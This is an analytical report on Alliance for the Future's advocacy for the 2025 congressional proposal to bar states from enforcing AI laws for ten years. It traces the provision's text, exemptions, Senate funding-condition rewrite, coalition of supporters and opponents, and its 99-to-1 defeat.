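# Alliance for the Future and the 2025 Proposal to Bar States from Enforcing AI Laws for Ten Years

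## The organization and the provision it backed

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) is a small Washington nonprofit that campaigns against restrictive regulation of artificial intelligence. In May 2025 it backed a moratorium in that year's federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. AFTF has since continued to campaign for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

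### Alliance for the Future

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) launched in 2024 to "oppose the escalating panic around AI", according to its *About Us* page. Its chairman, Perry Metzger, is a computer scientist who runs an AI startup. Guillaume Verdon, a board member, runs the AI hardware company Extropic and helped found effective accelerationism, a movement whose followers see unrestricted technological progress as the answer to problems such as poverty and war. The other board member, Jon Askonas, teaches politics at the Catholic University of America. Neil Siefring, a senior fellow, is probably the most useful person on the page for a campaign aimed at Congress, because he was once a senior staffer in the House of Representatives.

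Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer who writes a newsletter on AI, was the group's executive director. The page now lists him under "Alumni", without a leaving date or successor. Reason's author page, *Brian Chau*, still gives his old title beside his article attacking a California AI bill, so he probably held the post during the 2024 fight over that state's SB 1047. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, lists AFTF among the bill's opponents.

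AFTF is a 501(c)(4), the tax-code category for "social welfare" organizations. It can lobby without the limits that apply to ordinary charities, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. AFTF's page lists no budget, donors or staff numbers. Such figures would normally appear in tax returns and lobbying disclosures. The description of AFTF as "small" is based on its roster, which has five current names.

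Three ideas in the Alliance for the Future (AFTF) manifesto bear on state law. First, AFTF argues that government should ban harmful acts, not the tools used to commit them. If someone writes software in the C++ programming language to defraud people, the law punishes the fraudster and not every C++ programmer. Second, AFTF opposes new agencies and licensing schemes, which it regards as ways for established companies to lock out competitors. Third, it argues that nobody can feasibly regulate "artificial intelligence" as a category, because AI is a set of statistical methods that will end up inside almost every business. AFTF says regulating it would be "like regulating statistics or economics".

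A federal AI agency would conflict with the manifesto as much as a Californian one would, which matters for the kind of preemption the group might want.

### Two kinds of preemption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress usually preempts state rules by writing a national rule on the same matter. Utah, for instance, requires certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. If Congress wrote its own disclosure rule and barred states from adding to it, consumers would be covered by the federal rule instead of Utah's.

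A moratorium would remove Utah's rule without replacing it. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing, *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), describes preemption without any federal legislation on the subject as uncommon, but says Congress doesn't need a separate AI law to preempt the states. In *Policy analysis*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan hesitates to call a moratorium preemption, because preemption usually commits the federal government to its own policy. He sees the moratorium as a fallback that may be easier to defend under principles of federalism. Alvin Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), a law review article opposing the provision, calls it "barren of substitute oversight".

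The House Republicans behind the moratorium talked about a federal standard. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said "We know we have to have a national standard", according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). He credited the moratorium's language to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and members of the House AI Task Force, which Obernolte had co-chaired. Obernolte told the committee that "No one wants this to go on for ten years", according to Justin Hendrix's *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). But the provision neither required Congress to write a standard nor set a date for one.

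Much therefore depended on whether Congress would use the time to pass a federal law. Obernolte thought state laws were the obstacle. State legislatures had resisted a federal privacy law because they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks", he said at a hearing covered in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, and he expected the same resistance to a federal AI law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, argued that Congress had failed to legislate on privacy and social media and would fail on AI too, so the states would have been stopped from regulating for nothing. Obernolte's argument explains how a pause might remove an obstacle, but it explains less clearly why Congress would then act, since the companies with the most reason to want one federal law in place of fifty state laws would already be free of the state laws.

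A pause without a national standard arguably suits AFTF better, because such a standard would still regulate AI as a category and might bring a new agency with it.

The idea had come from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, where Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period" for AI in May 2024. His model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which kept states from imposing new taxes on internet access. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the same law at a May 2025 hearing and called it a ten-year moratorium. The law's initial term was three years, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. It also dealt with taxes on online trade, which are much more plainly a matter of interstate commerce than AI development is.

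### Why it was in a budget bill

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats. However, the Byrd Rule bars provisions from such a bill if they have no budgetary effect or if their budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to a policy aim. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. The presiding officer decides, on the advice of an official called the Parliamentarian, and it takes 60 votes to waive the rule.

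This is why the moratorium sat inside section 43201, which also gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Obernolte called the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that spending. As Zweifel-Keegan reconstructs the argument, a patchwork of state laws (the supporters' term for rules that differ from state to state) would slow the spread of commercial AI and so make it harder for the government to buy. He expected critics to find this contrived, and that criticism seems fair. The ban applied to the states, which received none of the money, and the text has no clause tying the ban to the spending.

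### What section 43201(c) would have done

Under the House bill, no state or "political subdivision" (such as a city or county) could enforce, for ten years from enactment, any law or regulation of its own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". This wording is in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), from the Transparency Coalition, which opposed the measure, gives the same operative text as the version the House approved.

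The provision would have barred states from enforcing AI laws, but not from passing them. Even Maria Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, grants this in her memo *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, though she doubts that many states would bother. The provision covered "any law" regardless of date, so a statute already in force in May 2025 would have been treated the same as one passed in 2030. DLA Piper points out that the text leaves open whether, after the ten years ended, a state could pursue violations committed during the pause.

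The bill defines its terms broadly. It uses an existing federal definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system is any computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" whose output, such as a score or a recommendation, materially influences or replaces a human decision. A tenant-screening score from an ordinary statistical model would seem to qualify, even though most people wouldn't call any part of it AI. AFTF argues in its manifesto that AI is too much like statistics for anyone to regulate as a category, but the provision it supported had to define that category in order to protect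 it, and the definition included statistical modeling.

The exemptions take the most work. One protected any provision of a law "to the extent that" breaking it carries a criminal penalty. The other protected a state law that meets these conditions:

- its "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning in a way that helps AI's adoption;
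- it puts no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability and so on) unless federal law imposes the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on non-AI systems that do a comparable job;
- it charges no fee or bond unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

Supporters relied on the second condition. A generally applicable, or technology-neutral, law applies whether or not anyone used AI, as a ban on fraud does. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* calls the clause a "crucial exception" suggesting that a general consumer protection law could still apply to AI. Obernolte told colleagues that where such laws do not target AI specifically, "the states will be free to do that". Zweifel-Keegan, reading the committee's draft, also thought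 the ban seemed designed to avoid affecting technology-neutral laws.

The word "and" joins the exemption's three conditions, so on a literal reading a law has to meet all of them. The first requires that the law's primary purpose be to promote AI, and no consumer protection statute has that purpose. On that reading, the exemption saves almost nothing except laws that help AI. A supporter can reasonably reply that a general fraud law does not "regulate" AI systems and so never needs the exemption, and a court might well accept that. But then it is hard to see why the drafters wrote a clause about generally applicable laws. The intention was probably what Obernolte said it was, but the text expressed it poorly.

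### From committee to the House floor

Guthrie released the text on Sunday, May 11, 2025. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Guthrie's committee, proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium, but it failed 24 to 29, according to Privacy Daily. The committee then approved the text early on the following Wednesday. At that stage the ban covered any state law "regulating" AI and had no criminal exemption.

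The US House of Representatives' *Comparative Print* marks the edits made before the floor vote. The new version spelled out "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating", confined the ban to systems that had entered interstate commerce, and added the exemption for criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the edits followed talks with consumer protection groups and dealt with enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The drafters also rearranged the list of exemptions. They put an "or" between the two kinds of AI-promoting law but kept the "and" before the last condition, which makes the "and" less likely to be a mistake. The House-passed text also applied the ban to laws "of that State or a political subdivision thereof", a phrase that is not in the print. This seems to leave a state attorney general free to enforce federal statutes against AI companies.

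Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to have the moratorium removed in the House Rules Committee. The House passed the whole bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. The vote is weak evidence of what members thought about AI, because the bill was a huge package of tax and spending measures, which drew far more attention than the moratorium did.

From the start, the provision exempted laws that promote AI, and the House added an exemption for criminal laws. Hung, writing after the provision's defeat, quotes the committee's earlier wording and goes too far in concluding that it barred state laws "entirely", existing or new, "regardless of alignment or aim".

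### One law suspended, one law spared

Colorado's AI act is the clearest example of a law that the moratorium would have suspended. The act was then scheduled to take effect on February 1, 2026, and would require developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. If a Colorado employer used résumé-screening software that was sold nationwide, for example, the act would regulate an AI system in interstate commerce. The first exemption would not cover the act on any reading, because the act is meant to protect consumers rather than speed up adoption, imposes a substantive duty, and singles out AI. The second would not cover it either, because its penalties are civil. Colorado could have kept the act on its books but could not have enforced it until 2035. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and had reason to make her list of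 affected laws long, but neutral sources, including Zweifel-Keegan and MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, agree with her about Colorado.

States could still have enforced laws that make it a crime to distribute AI-generated sexual images of a real person. Such laws explicitly regulate AI output, but the provision exempted them because they carry a criminal penalty. The exemption applied only "to the extent" of that penalty, so it could cover just part of a statute. A prosecutor could charge the person who distributed the images, while the victim's right to sue under the same act might be suspended. Cantwell lists such lawsuits among those the provision would probably have blocked, although she allows that Washington State's version might count as neutral and survive.

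The proposal would similarly have blocked parts of state privacy laws. Cantwell names 17 states that let consumers opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of things like a person's finances or health. States could not have enforced those opt-out clauses, but the rest of each privacy law would have stayed in force if a court found that the clauses could be separated from it.

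## What AFTF told the House and Senate in May 2025

AFTF made its case for the moratorium in two short documents. The first, *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI*, is unsigned and undated, but it probably dates from May 14, because in it AFTF thanked Guthrie for the committee's vote "last night". AFTF also urged the House to send the provision to the Senate. On May 28, Alliance for the Future (2025) wrote to the Senate and asked it to keep the House's wording. Metzger signed the letter and addressed it to the two party leaders, John Thune and Charles Schumer, and to Cruz and Cantwell of the Commerce Committee. Neither Chau nor Verdon appears in either document.

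Together the documents make this argument:

- State legislatures are considering a very large number of AI bills.
- Rules that conflict from state to state are hardest on small firms.
- A pause would give Congress time to write a national standard.
- Technology-neutral laws would protect the public in the meantime.
- Other countries are moving quickly, so the United States can't afford fragmentation.

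AFTF made the point about small firms only in the statement and the point about technology-neutral laws only in the letter. It described the pause only as temporary, without mentioning in either document that it would last ten years.

### More than a thousand bills

AFTF told the senators that more than a thousand AI bills were "currently pending" in state legislatures. Many people used that number in May 2025, but usually for something slightly different. Thierer (2025), testifying before a House subcommittee, spoke of over 1,000 AI-related bills "already introduced" that year, and R Street Institute describes this as a national total, with state bills making up the vast majority. A bill that dies in committee still counts as introduced. Zweifel-Keegan observed in mid-May that state sessions were winding down, so probably far fewer bills were pending than had been introduced.

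Most of the bills would also have had little effect on private AI companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect private-sector AI. It leaves out hundreds that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes, support workforce training or set up task forces. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* uses the wider count of over 1,000 bills. The most common theme among those bills is government's own use of AI, with 223 bills.

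Few of the bills passed. Future of Privacy Forum found that 20 of the 210 bills it counted, around 9%, had become law or cleared the legislature. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counts 260 measures as of June 27, 2025, of which 22 had passed. The two groups used different criteria for which bills to count.

AFTF had neither count in May. Twenty laws a year is still a lot for a company that sells software in every state. The laws add up from year to year, and one ambitious law in California could matter more than a dozen elsewhere. Companies also have to watch bills that may fail. But a thousand bills is a poor measure of the burden. The "hundreds" in AFTF's earlier statement, on May 14, was closer to the number that could affect private companies.

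### Small firms and conflicting rules

The claim about small firms is plausible. A company of ten people spends nearly as much on reading a new statute and documenting its compliance as a company of ten thousand does, so it gives up a larger share of its budget. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the House hearing on May 21, made a similar argument. He said that much of the AI market consists of small start-ups and that heavy regulation might mean "the next great American company never makes it", according to remarks published in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America's AI Opportunity*.

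Iskandar Haykel, an opponent, accepts part of this argument. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025), Haykel's critical analysis for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, grants that preemption would in principle spare start-ups high compliance costs and prevent a fragmented set of rules.

How much small firms would save depends on how many state laws apply to them, and Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports thinks that often none do. In Justin Hendrix's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (2025), a collection of comments from both sides, Brookman points out that states have mostly legislated on narrow uses such as self-driving cars, deepfakes and mental health chatbots. Those laws don't apply to a start-up that makes accounting software, and SB 1047 would not have covered it either.

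Small businesses also buy AI and deal with companies that use it, which is presumably why Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) includes small and mid-sized businesses among those the moratorium could "severely disadvantage". In her memo, Cantwell gives the example of AI systems that set rents, which San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had banned. She argues that these systems let landlords collude and raise costs for small businesses as well as consumers.

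AFTF wrote of "conflicting rules in every jurisdiction", but neither document cites two state laws where obeying one means breaking the other. Illinois requires employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to evaluate a video interview. A company that also operates in Utah can comply with both that law and Utah's disclosure rule for generative AI. Complying with both costs money, and AFTF is probably right that this burdens small companies more, but that is a weaker objection than saying the laws conflict.

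### "New" laws and the House text

In both documents, AFTF misdescribed the provision as applying to new state laws, when it also covered existing ones. In the statement, AFTF called it a moratorium on "new state-level AI regulations". In the letter, it told senators that the House language "temporarily prevents new AI-specific state laws from taking effect". *HR 1*, as the House passed it, says that no state "may enforce" "any law or regulation" of the kind it describes.

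For example, Illinois passed its video interview law in 2019, and Haykel rates it as likely to fall under the moratorium. Utah's disclosure law had been in force for a year when AFTF wrote to the Senate. Both states could have kept enforcing these laws under the pause AFTF described, but the House text would have required them to stop.

AFTF may have been thinking of laws like Colorado's, which could fairly be called "new" because the state had passed them but not yet begun to enforce them. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who opposed the moratorium, thought its application to existing laws "may have been a drafting error". However, the words "any law or regulation" were also in the committee's version, and the House kept them while editing the rest of the sentence. AFTF's letter specifically praised the language that the House had adopted. Whether AFTF misread the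 text or simplified it, the difference was large enough to matter to a senator deciding how to vote, because the House bill would have suspended some existing protections that a freeze on new laws would have left in place.

AFTF also understated what the provision would let states do when it told senators that states could enforce "existing, technology-neutral laws". The exemption has no cutoff date, so states could also have passed new ones, as Thierer points out in Hendrix's collection.

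### Would technology-neutral laws have been enough?

In its letter, AFTF said states would keep their authority over consumer protection, civil rights and public safety. The exemption for generally applicable laws largely supports this, at least if courts followed the drafters' apparent intent. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, says the only question is whether a law singles out AI.

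Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union disputes this. He reads the "and" in the exemption literally, which would leave general laws outside it. He also thinks the ban covers such laws in the first place, because a law can regulate something without singling it out. A speed limit regulates trucks even though it also applies to cars and scooters. Barring enforcement of general laws seems far from what the sponsors wanted, but Venzke argues that courts would follow the plain meaning of the text rather than supporters' comments at a hearing.

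Brookman raises a different problem with the exemption, which compares AI systems with non-AI systems that provide "comparable functions". Some uses of AI, such as realistic deepfakes or the automated screening of thousands of job applicants, may have no non-AI counterpart. He expects courts to take years to settle how the exemption applies in those cases.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024 to protect musicians from imitations of their voices, shows how uncertain the category of "generally applicable" laws is. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Charlie Bullock (2025) notes that the act bans copying a voice by any technological means, although legislators plainly had AI in mind. He reports that experts agree very little on whether the the category would cover such a law. For Haykel, the outcome might depend on whether a court looked at the 2024 amendment alone or at the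 whole statute it amended. AFTF's assurance to the Senate therefore reasonably described the exemption's aim, but nobody could say with confidence which laws the exemption would save.

Even a general law that clearly survived the moratorium might have become harder to use. Demand Progress and more than a hundred other organizations (2025), in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, argued that without transparency rules, state regulators often could not learn enough about an AI system to enforce laws against discrimination or negligence. Suppose an Illinois employer uses software that rejects applicants from certain zip codes that stand in for race. A general ban on racial discrimination would still apply. But a 2024 Illinois law also requires the employer to disclose that it uses AI in such decisions, and the moratorium would probably have suspended that requirement. An applicant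 who never learns that software rejected her is unlikely to bring a discrimination claim. AFTF didn't address this problem in either document.

State attorneys general had a direct stake because they enforce state law. In May 2025, a bipartisan group of 40 of them, including Utah's, wrote that the moratorium was "neither respectful to states nor responsible public policy", as Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy reports in Hendrix's collection.

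In 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general's office advised that existing consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI just as they do elsewhere. Thierer quotes this advice as evidence that states don't need special AI laws, which is one of the better arguments on AFTF's side. Demand Progress and its co-signers cite the same advice as a sign of enforcement that the moratorium would block. Which of them is right depends on whether the exemption would have let Massachusetts keep enforcing the laws the advice covers.

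### Which state laws were at risk

Haykel's June 6 analysis is more useful than most of the opposition's material because he assesses each law separately and admits doubt. Americans for Responsible Innovation had signed the Demand Progress letter, so it wasn't neutral. Haykel examined 16 enacted state laws in five policy areas and rated the chance that the moratorium would void each one as likely, possible or unlikely. He considered both the House text and a Senate version released on June 5.

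| Policy area | Ratings | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer protection and algorithmic interaction | 2 likely, 1 possible | Illinois: no discriminatory use of AI in employment (likely) |
| Government use of AI | 1 possible, 2 unlikely | New Hampshire: limits on AI use by state agencies (unlikely) |
| Children's online safety | 3 possible | New York: limits on addictive feeds for minors (possible) |
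| Developer and deployer transparency | 3 likely | Illinois: notice and consent for AI in video interviews (likely) |
| Generative AI harms | 1 likely, 3 possible | California: disclosure of training data (likely) |

Haykel picked these laws as illustrations, so we can't use the six "likely" ratings out of 16 to estimate what share of all state AI laws was at risk. The ratings do suggest that the real disagreement was over whether the moratorium would reach laws about other subjects that happened to involve an algorithm. Few people on either side doubted that it would reach laws written specifically about private companies' use of AI, and AFTF wanted it to.

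New York's law on addictive feeds is one of these. It restricts the algorithmic feeds that social media platforms can show to minors and requires parental consent. AFTF said in its May 14 statement that the effort was "focused solely on AI" and was "not about broader tech or telecom issues". That was probably a correct description of the sponsors' aim, and Haykel agrees that such laws don't appear to be the intended target. But a feed that ranks posts by a statistical model seems to fit the bill's definitions, so a platform could have argued that New York had to stop enforcing the law. Under Chilson's test, if the law doesn't single out AI, New York could still enforce it.

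Opponents of the moratorium disagreed about whether it would preempt New Hampshire's law on state agencies. Cantwell says it would, because the law governs how the state uses commercial AI. Haykel thinks it probably wouldn't, because the law doesn't seem to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. His reading fits the House text better, since the House added the interstate commerce wording after the committee vote.

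### Time for Congress to act

AFTF argued in the statement that a pause would give Congress time to create a "unified and national AI policy framework", which states could help shape through hearings and consultations. In the letter, it spoke of "breathing room". Republicans at the May 21 hearing made the same argument, according to News From The States.

The House text committed Congress to neither the framework nor the consultations. A law can't really force a future Congress to legislate, but the drafters could have made the pause conditional, for instance by ending it after two years unless Congress had passed a standard. That would have matched AFTF's argument much better than a fixed ten years, which would have run whether or not Congress acted.

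The argument persuaded Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, even though a moratorium could block the state AI act he had signed. He supported a federal moratorium to give Congress a chance to "create a true 50-state solution", his spokesman said in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

What AFTF itself wanted from Congress is less clear. It called for "smart, enforceable federal standards" in the statement, but had argued in its manifesto that nobody can feasibly regulate AI as a category. The two positions are compatible if the federal standards apply to harmful acts in general. But AFTF did not name a standard it would support in either document, so senators could not tell whether the pause was meant to lead to federal rules or to replace them.

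### Other countries

AFTF's last premise was that "other countries are moving quickly" and that a fragmented United States would fall behind in "both innovation and influence". AFTF did not name any of these countries. Bilirakis said China was "close on our heels", and Thierer warned against following Europe, which he thinks ruined its own technology sector with too much regulation.

It is hard to dispute that rivals are moving quickly, but this supports a moratorium only if state laws would noticeably slow American developers. AFTF offered no evidence that they would, and a disclosure rule for Utah businesses is unlikely to affect competition with China. The argument is stronger for laws aimed at the most advanced models, because one such law in a large state could bind every leading developer. Haykel says the moratorium would have curbed bills of this kind, such as SB 1047 and New York's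 proposed RAISE Act. But Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act was still a bill, so in May 2025 AFTF was warning about laws that states might pass.

AFTF hoped that a national approach would "help ensure that American values shape the global future of AI". That hope is harder to reconcile with the provision, because other governments can copy or negotiate over American rules, but the moratorium contained none for them to adopt.

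## The Senate fight, AFTF's allies and the 99 to 1 defeat

AFTF had asked the Senate to keep the House's wording, but a flat ban on state enforcement looked likely to break the Byrd Rule. On June 5, 2025, Cruz released a version that made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

### From a ban to a funding condition

The money belonged to BEAD, the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which has $42.45 billion for states to extend internet access. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces Cruz's text, which added $500 million to the program and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure. But a state that enforced the kind of AI law the moratorium covered could not receive BEAD money, and the Commerce Department could take back any it had already awarded that state.

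A condition on a grant is easier to defend as part of the spending than a ban on every state, including those that take no money. *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), published on Covington's Inside Global Tech, suggests that Cruz made the change for this reason.

Cruz also rewrote the exemptions. His version protected requirements that came from "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law" (rules that courts have built up case by case, such as those on negligence). But it left out the House's exemption for criminal penalties, so a state bound by the June 5 text might have had to stop prosecuting people under a law written specifically against AI-generated sexual images.

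The Senate Parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the provision on the weekend of June 21, which surprised people on both sides. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who was lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, said he had "never seen that before", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. People familiar with the review told Axios (2025) that a $25 million set-aside for AI infrastructure contracts had helped. The set-aside gave part of the section a small but measurable effect on the budget.

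### How much money states would have risked

Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, which was worth 1.2% of the BEAD program, but Cantwell said it applied to all of BEAD. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she argued that the Commerce Department could withdraw money it had already promised to a state and attach the moratorium when it paid the money out again.

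Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought a court would most likely read the text Cantwell's way. They raised a second problem in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025). The text provided that no state in the program "may enforce" the covered laws, and courts have let private companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company could therefore have asked a judge to block a state law even if the Commerce Department did nothing.

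Cruz published new text on June 25. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* called the $500 million program "optional". Cantwell replied the same day that the bill still held the full $42 billion "hostage". MacDonough reopened her review and ruled on June 27 that the provision could stay only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

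Obsolete read the text that followed to mean that a state could safely refuse the new money, but would put its whole BEAD share at risk if it accepted any. Poorer rural states would have found the offer harder to turn down. Montana and New York have BEAD allocations of about the same size, but Montana's equals 22% of its state budget, while New York's equals 0.3%.

This fit poorly with what AFTF wanted. Split evenly, $500 million is $10 million per state, and California could easily have refused its share and kept enforcing its AI laws. If the program was optional, as Cruz said, the patchwork of state laws would have survived in the states that regulate most. On Cantwell's reading, the provision came much closer to the national moratorium AFTF had asked for, but only because states could not afford to refuse the money.

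### The list of 41 supporters

AFTF continued to support the proposal. On June 27 the committee's Republican majority published statements from supporters, along with the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, which includes AFTF among its 41 entries.

The technology companies on the list include Google and Meta. The two venture capital firms are Andreessen Horowitz (listed as a16z, together with its co-founder Marc Andreessen) and General Catalyst. The largest group is trade associations, including TechNet, NetChoice and the National Association of Manufacturers. Free-market and conservative organizations such as the Cato Institute, Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth make up most of the rest, and AFTF fits best with them. Two entries are Trump administration officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House AI adviser David Sacks.

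Some of the names look odd, but the bill's definitions were broad. Three represent landlords or real estate technology, and were probably concerned about state and city bans on rent-setting software. R Street, where the idea of a pause originated, is not on the list. Neither are Amazon and Microsoft, although Obsolete cites Financial Times reporting that a lobbyist for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta was pushing for the moratorium.

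Some supporters did act together. In a joint letter of June 9, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), five other national associations and many state and local chambers backed the ten-year moratorium. All six national signatories are on the committee's list, and the local chambers probably account for a seventh entry, "Nearly 200 state and local Chambers of Commerce". The Meat Institute is on the list because it signed this letter. AFTF did not sign it. AFTF's place on the committee's list shows that it took the same position as Google and the Chamber, but this is much weaker evidence that it worked with them than a joint letter would be.

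AFTF could also have described the measure more accurately, as two other supporters did, apparently without expecting plain wording to lose votes. AFTF had told senators that the measure would stop "new" state laws from taking effect. In the Senate Commerce Committee's release *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the National Retail Federation twice said that it backed a pause on enforcing "both future and existing" state laws on AI. The federation also granted that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI". In the same release, the Consumer Technology Association called the measure a "10-year moratorium on the enforcement" of state and local AI laws, giving the length that AFTF had left out.

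### Does the patchwork favor large firms?

In its statement after the defeat, AFTF argued that large technology firms may be able to afford "fifty different sets of rules" but that smaller developers, nonprofit labs and public interest researchers cannot. If so, state laws protect the biggest companies from competition, and Google and Meta had a reason to leave those laws alone. Both companies worked against them instead. American Edge, a group that Meta has funded with tens of millions of dollars, told Punchbowl News it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements for the moratorium.

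AFTF can reasonably reply that start-ups and large firms can both gain. If complying with state AI laws cost every developer $1 million a year, a start-up with $5 million in revenue would lose a fifth of it. Google would lose a tiny share of its revenue but would still rather keep the money. Ending the rules would help the start-up far more in proportion to its revenue, so support from large firms doesn't refute AFTF's claim. But it does suggest that those firms thought state laws cost them more than they gained from any protection the laws gave them against competitors.

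The reply works less well for laws that only large firms have to obey, because blocking them saves a small developer little or nothing. SB 1047 was aimed at developers of the largest models, and New York's law on addictive feeds matters a great deal to Meta.

It is also doubtful that companies face fifty separate sets of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that companies would build one national product that complies with other states' regulations, so even states without AI laws would get a more limited product. That is a good argument for a federal rule, because California can in effect regulate for Texas. But one product can comply with every state's laws only if those laws are compatible. When Obsolete's reporter asked supporters for two state AI laws that no company could obey at once, Neil Chilson pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Differing definitions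 make more work for lawyers, but they don't stop a company from complying in every state.

An unnamed technology lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that the push had come mainly from Andreessen Horowitz. The lobbyist said the large companies also wanted it but feared that asking would look greedy. If that is right, the main force behind the measure was an investor in start-ups, which fits AFTF's story better than the involvement of Google and Meta does.

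### The opposition

Opponents of the provision came from both parties. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to the Senate that they could not support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens" (quoted in Venzke 2025, a letter for the American Civil Liberties Union). The signatories included the governors of Utah, whose disclosure law was at risk, and Tennessee, the home state of Senator Marsha Blackburn.

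The Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025), a release from Cantwell's side of the committee, lists 260 state lawmakers as opponents of the moratorium, along with the 40 attorneys general who had written in May. Americans for Responsible Innovation coordinated the lawmakers' joint letter, according to Route Fifty's *Senate reconciliation bill text tweaks state AI regulation ban*. Cantwell's list also includes the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Teamsters union and the AI company Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

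Child-safety groups were probably the hardest opponents for a senator to dismiss. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give AI companies a license to market dangerous products.

The bill also faced trouble in the House, which had passed it by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said she regretted her vote and would oppose the bill if it came back with the moratorium in it.

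### The five-year compromise

Blackburn, a leading Republican critic, wanted to protect children's online safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act on imitated voices. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz announced a deal. It cut the pause from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing several kinds of "generally applicable" law, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

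However, the exemption covered such laws only where they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded the same evening that the deal would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. A comma separates the burden test from the list of examples, which suggests the test applies to the whole list. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI systems and what they produce, so nearly all its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily find that disproportionate.

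The deal may even have narrowed the exemption. Before the deal, a generally applicable law was exempt however much it burdened AI developers. Under the deal, a facial recognition or data protection law could have lost the exemption if it burdened AI more than other software.

R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defends the deal. It says the new examples clarify what the moratorium had always exempted, and predicts that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under other names. That could well have happened in some states. But R Street doesn't explain why the deal included a burden test, which the drafters didn't need to add if they only wanted to clarify the exemption.

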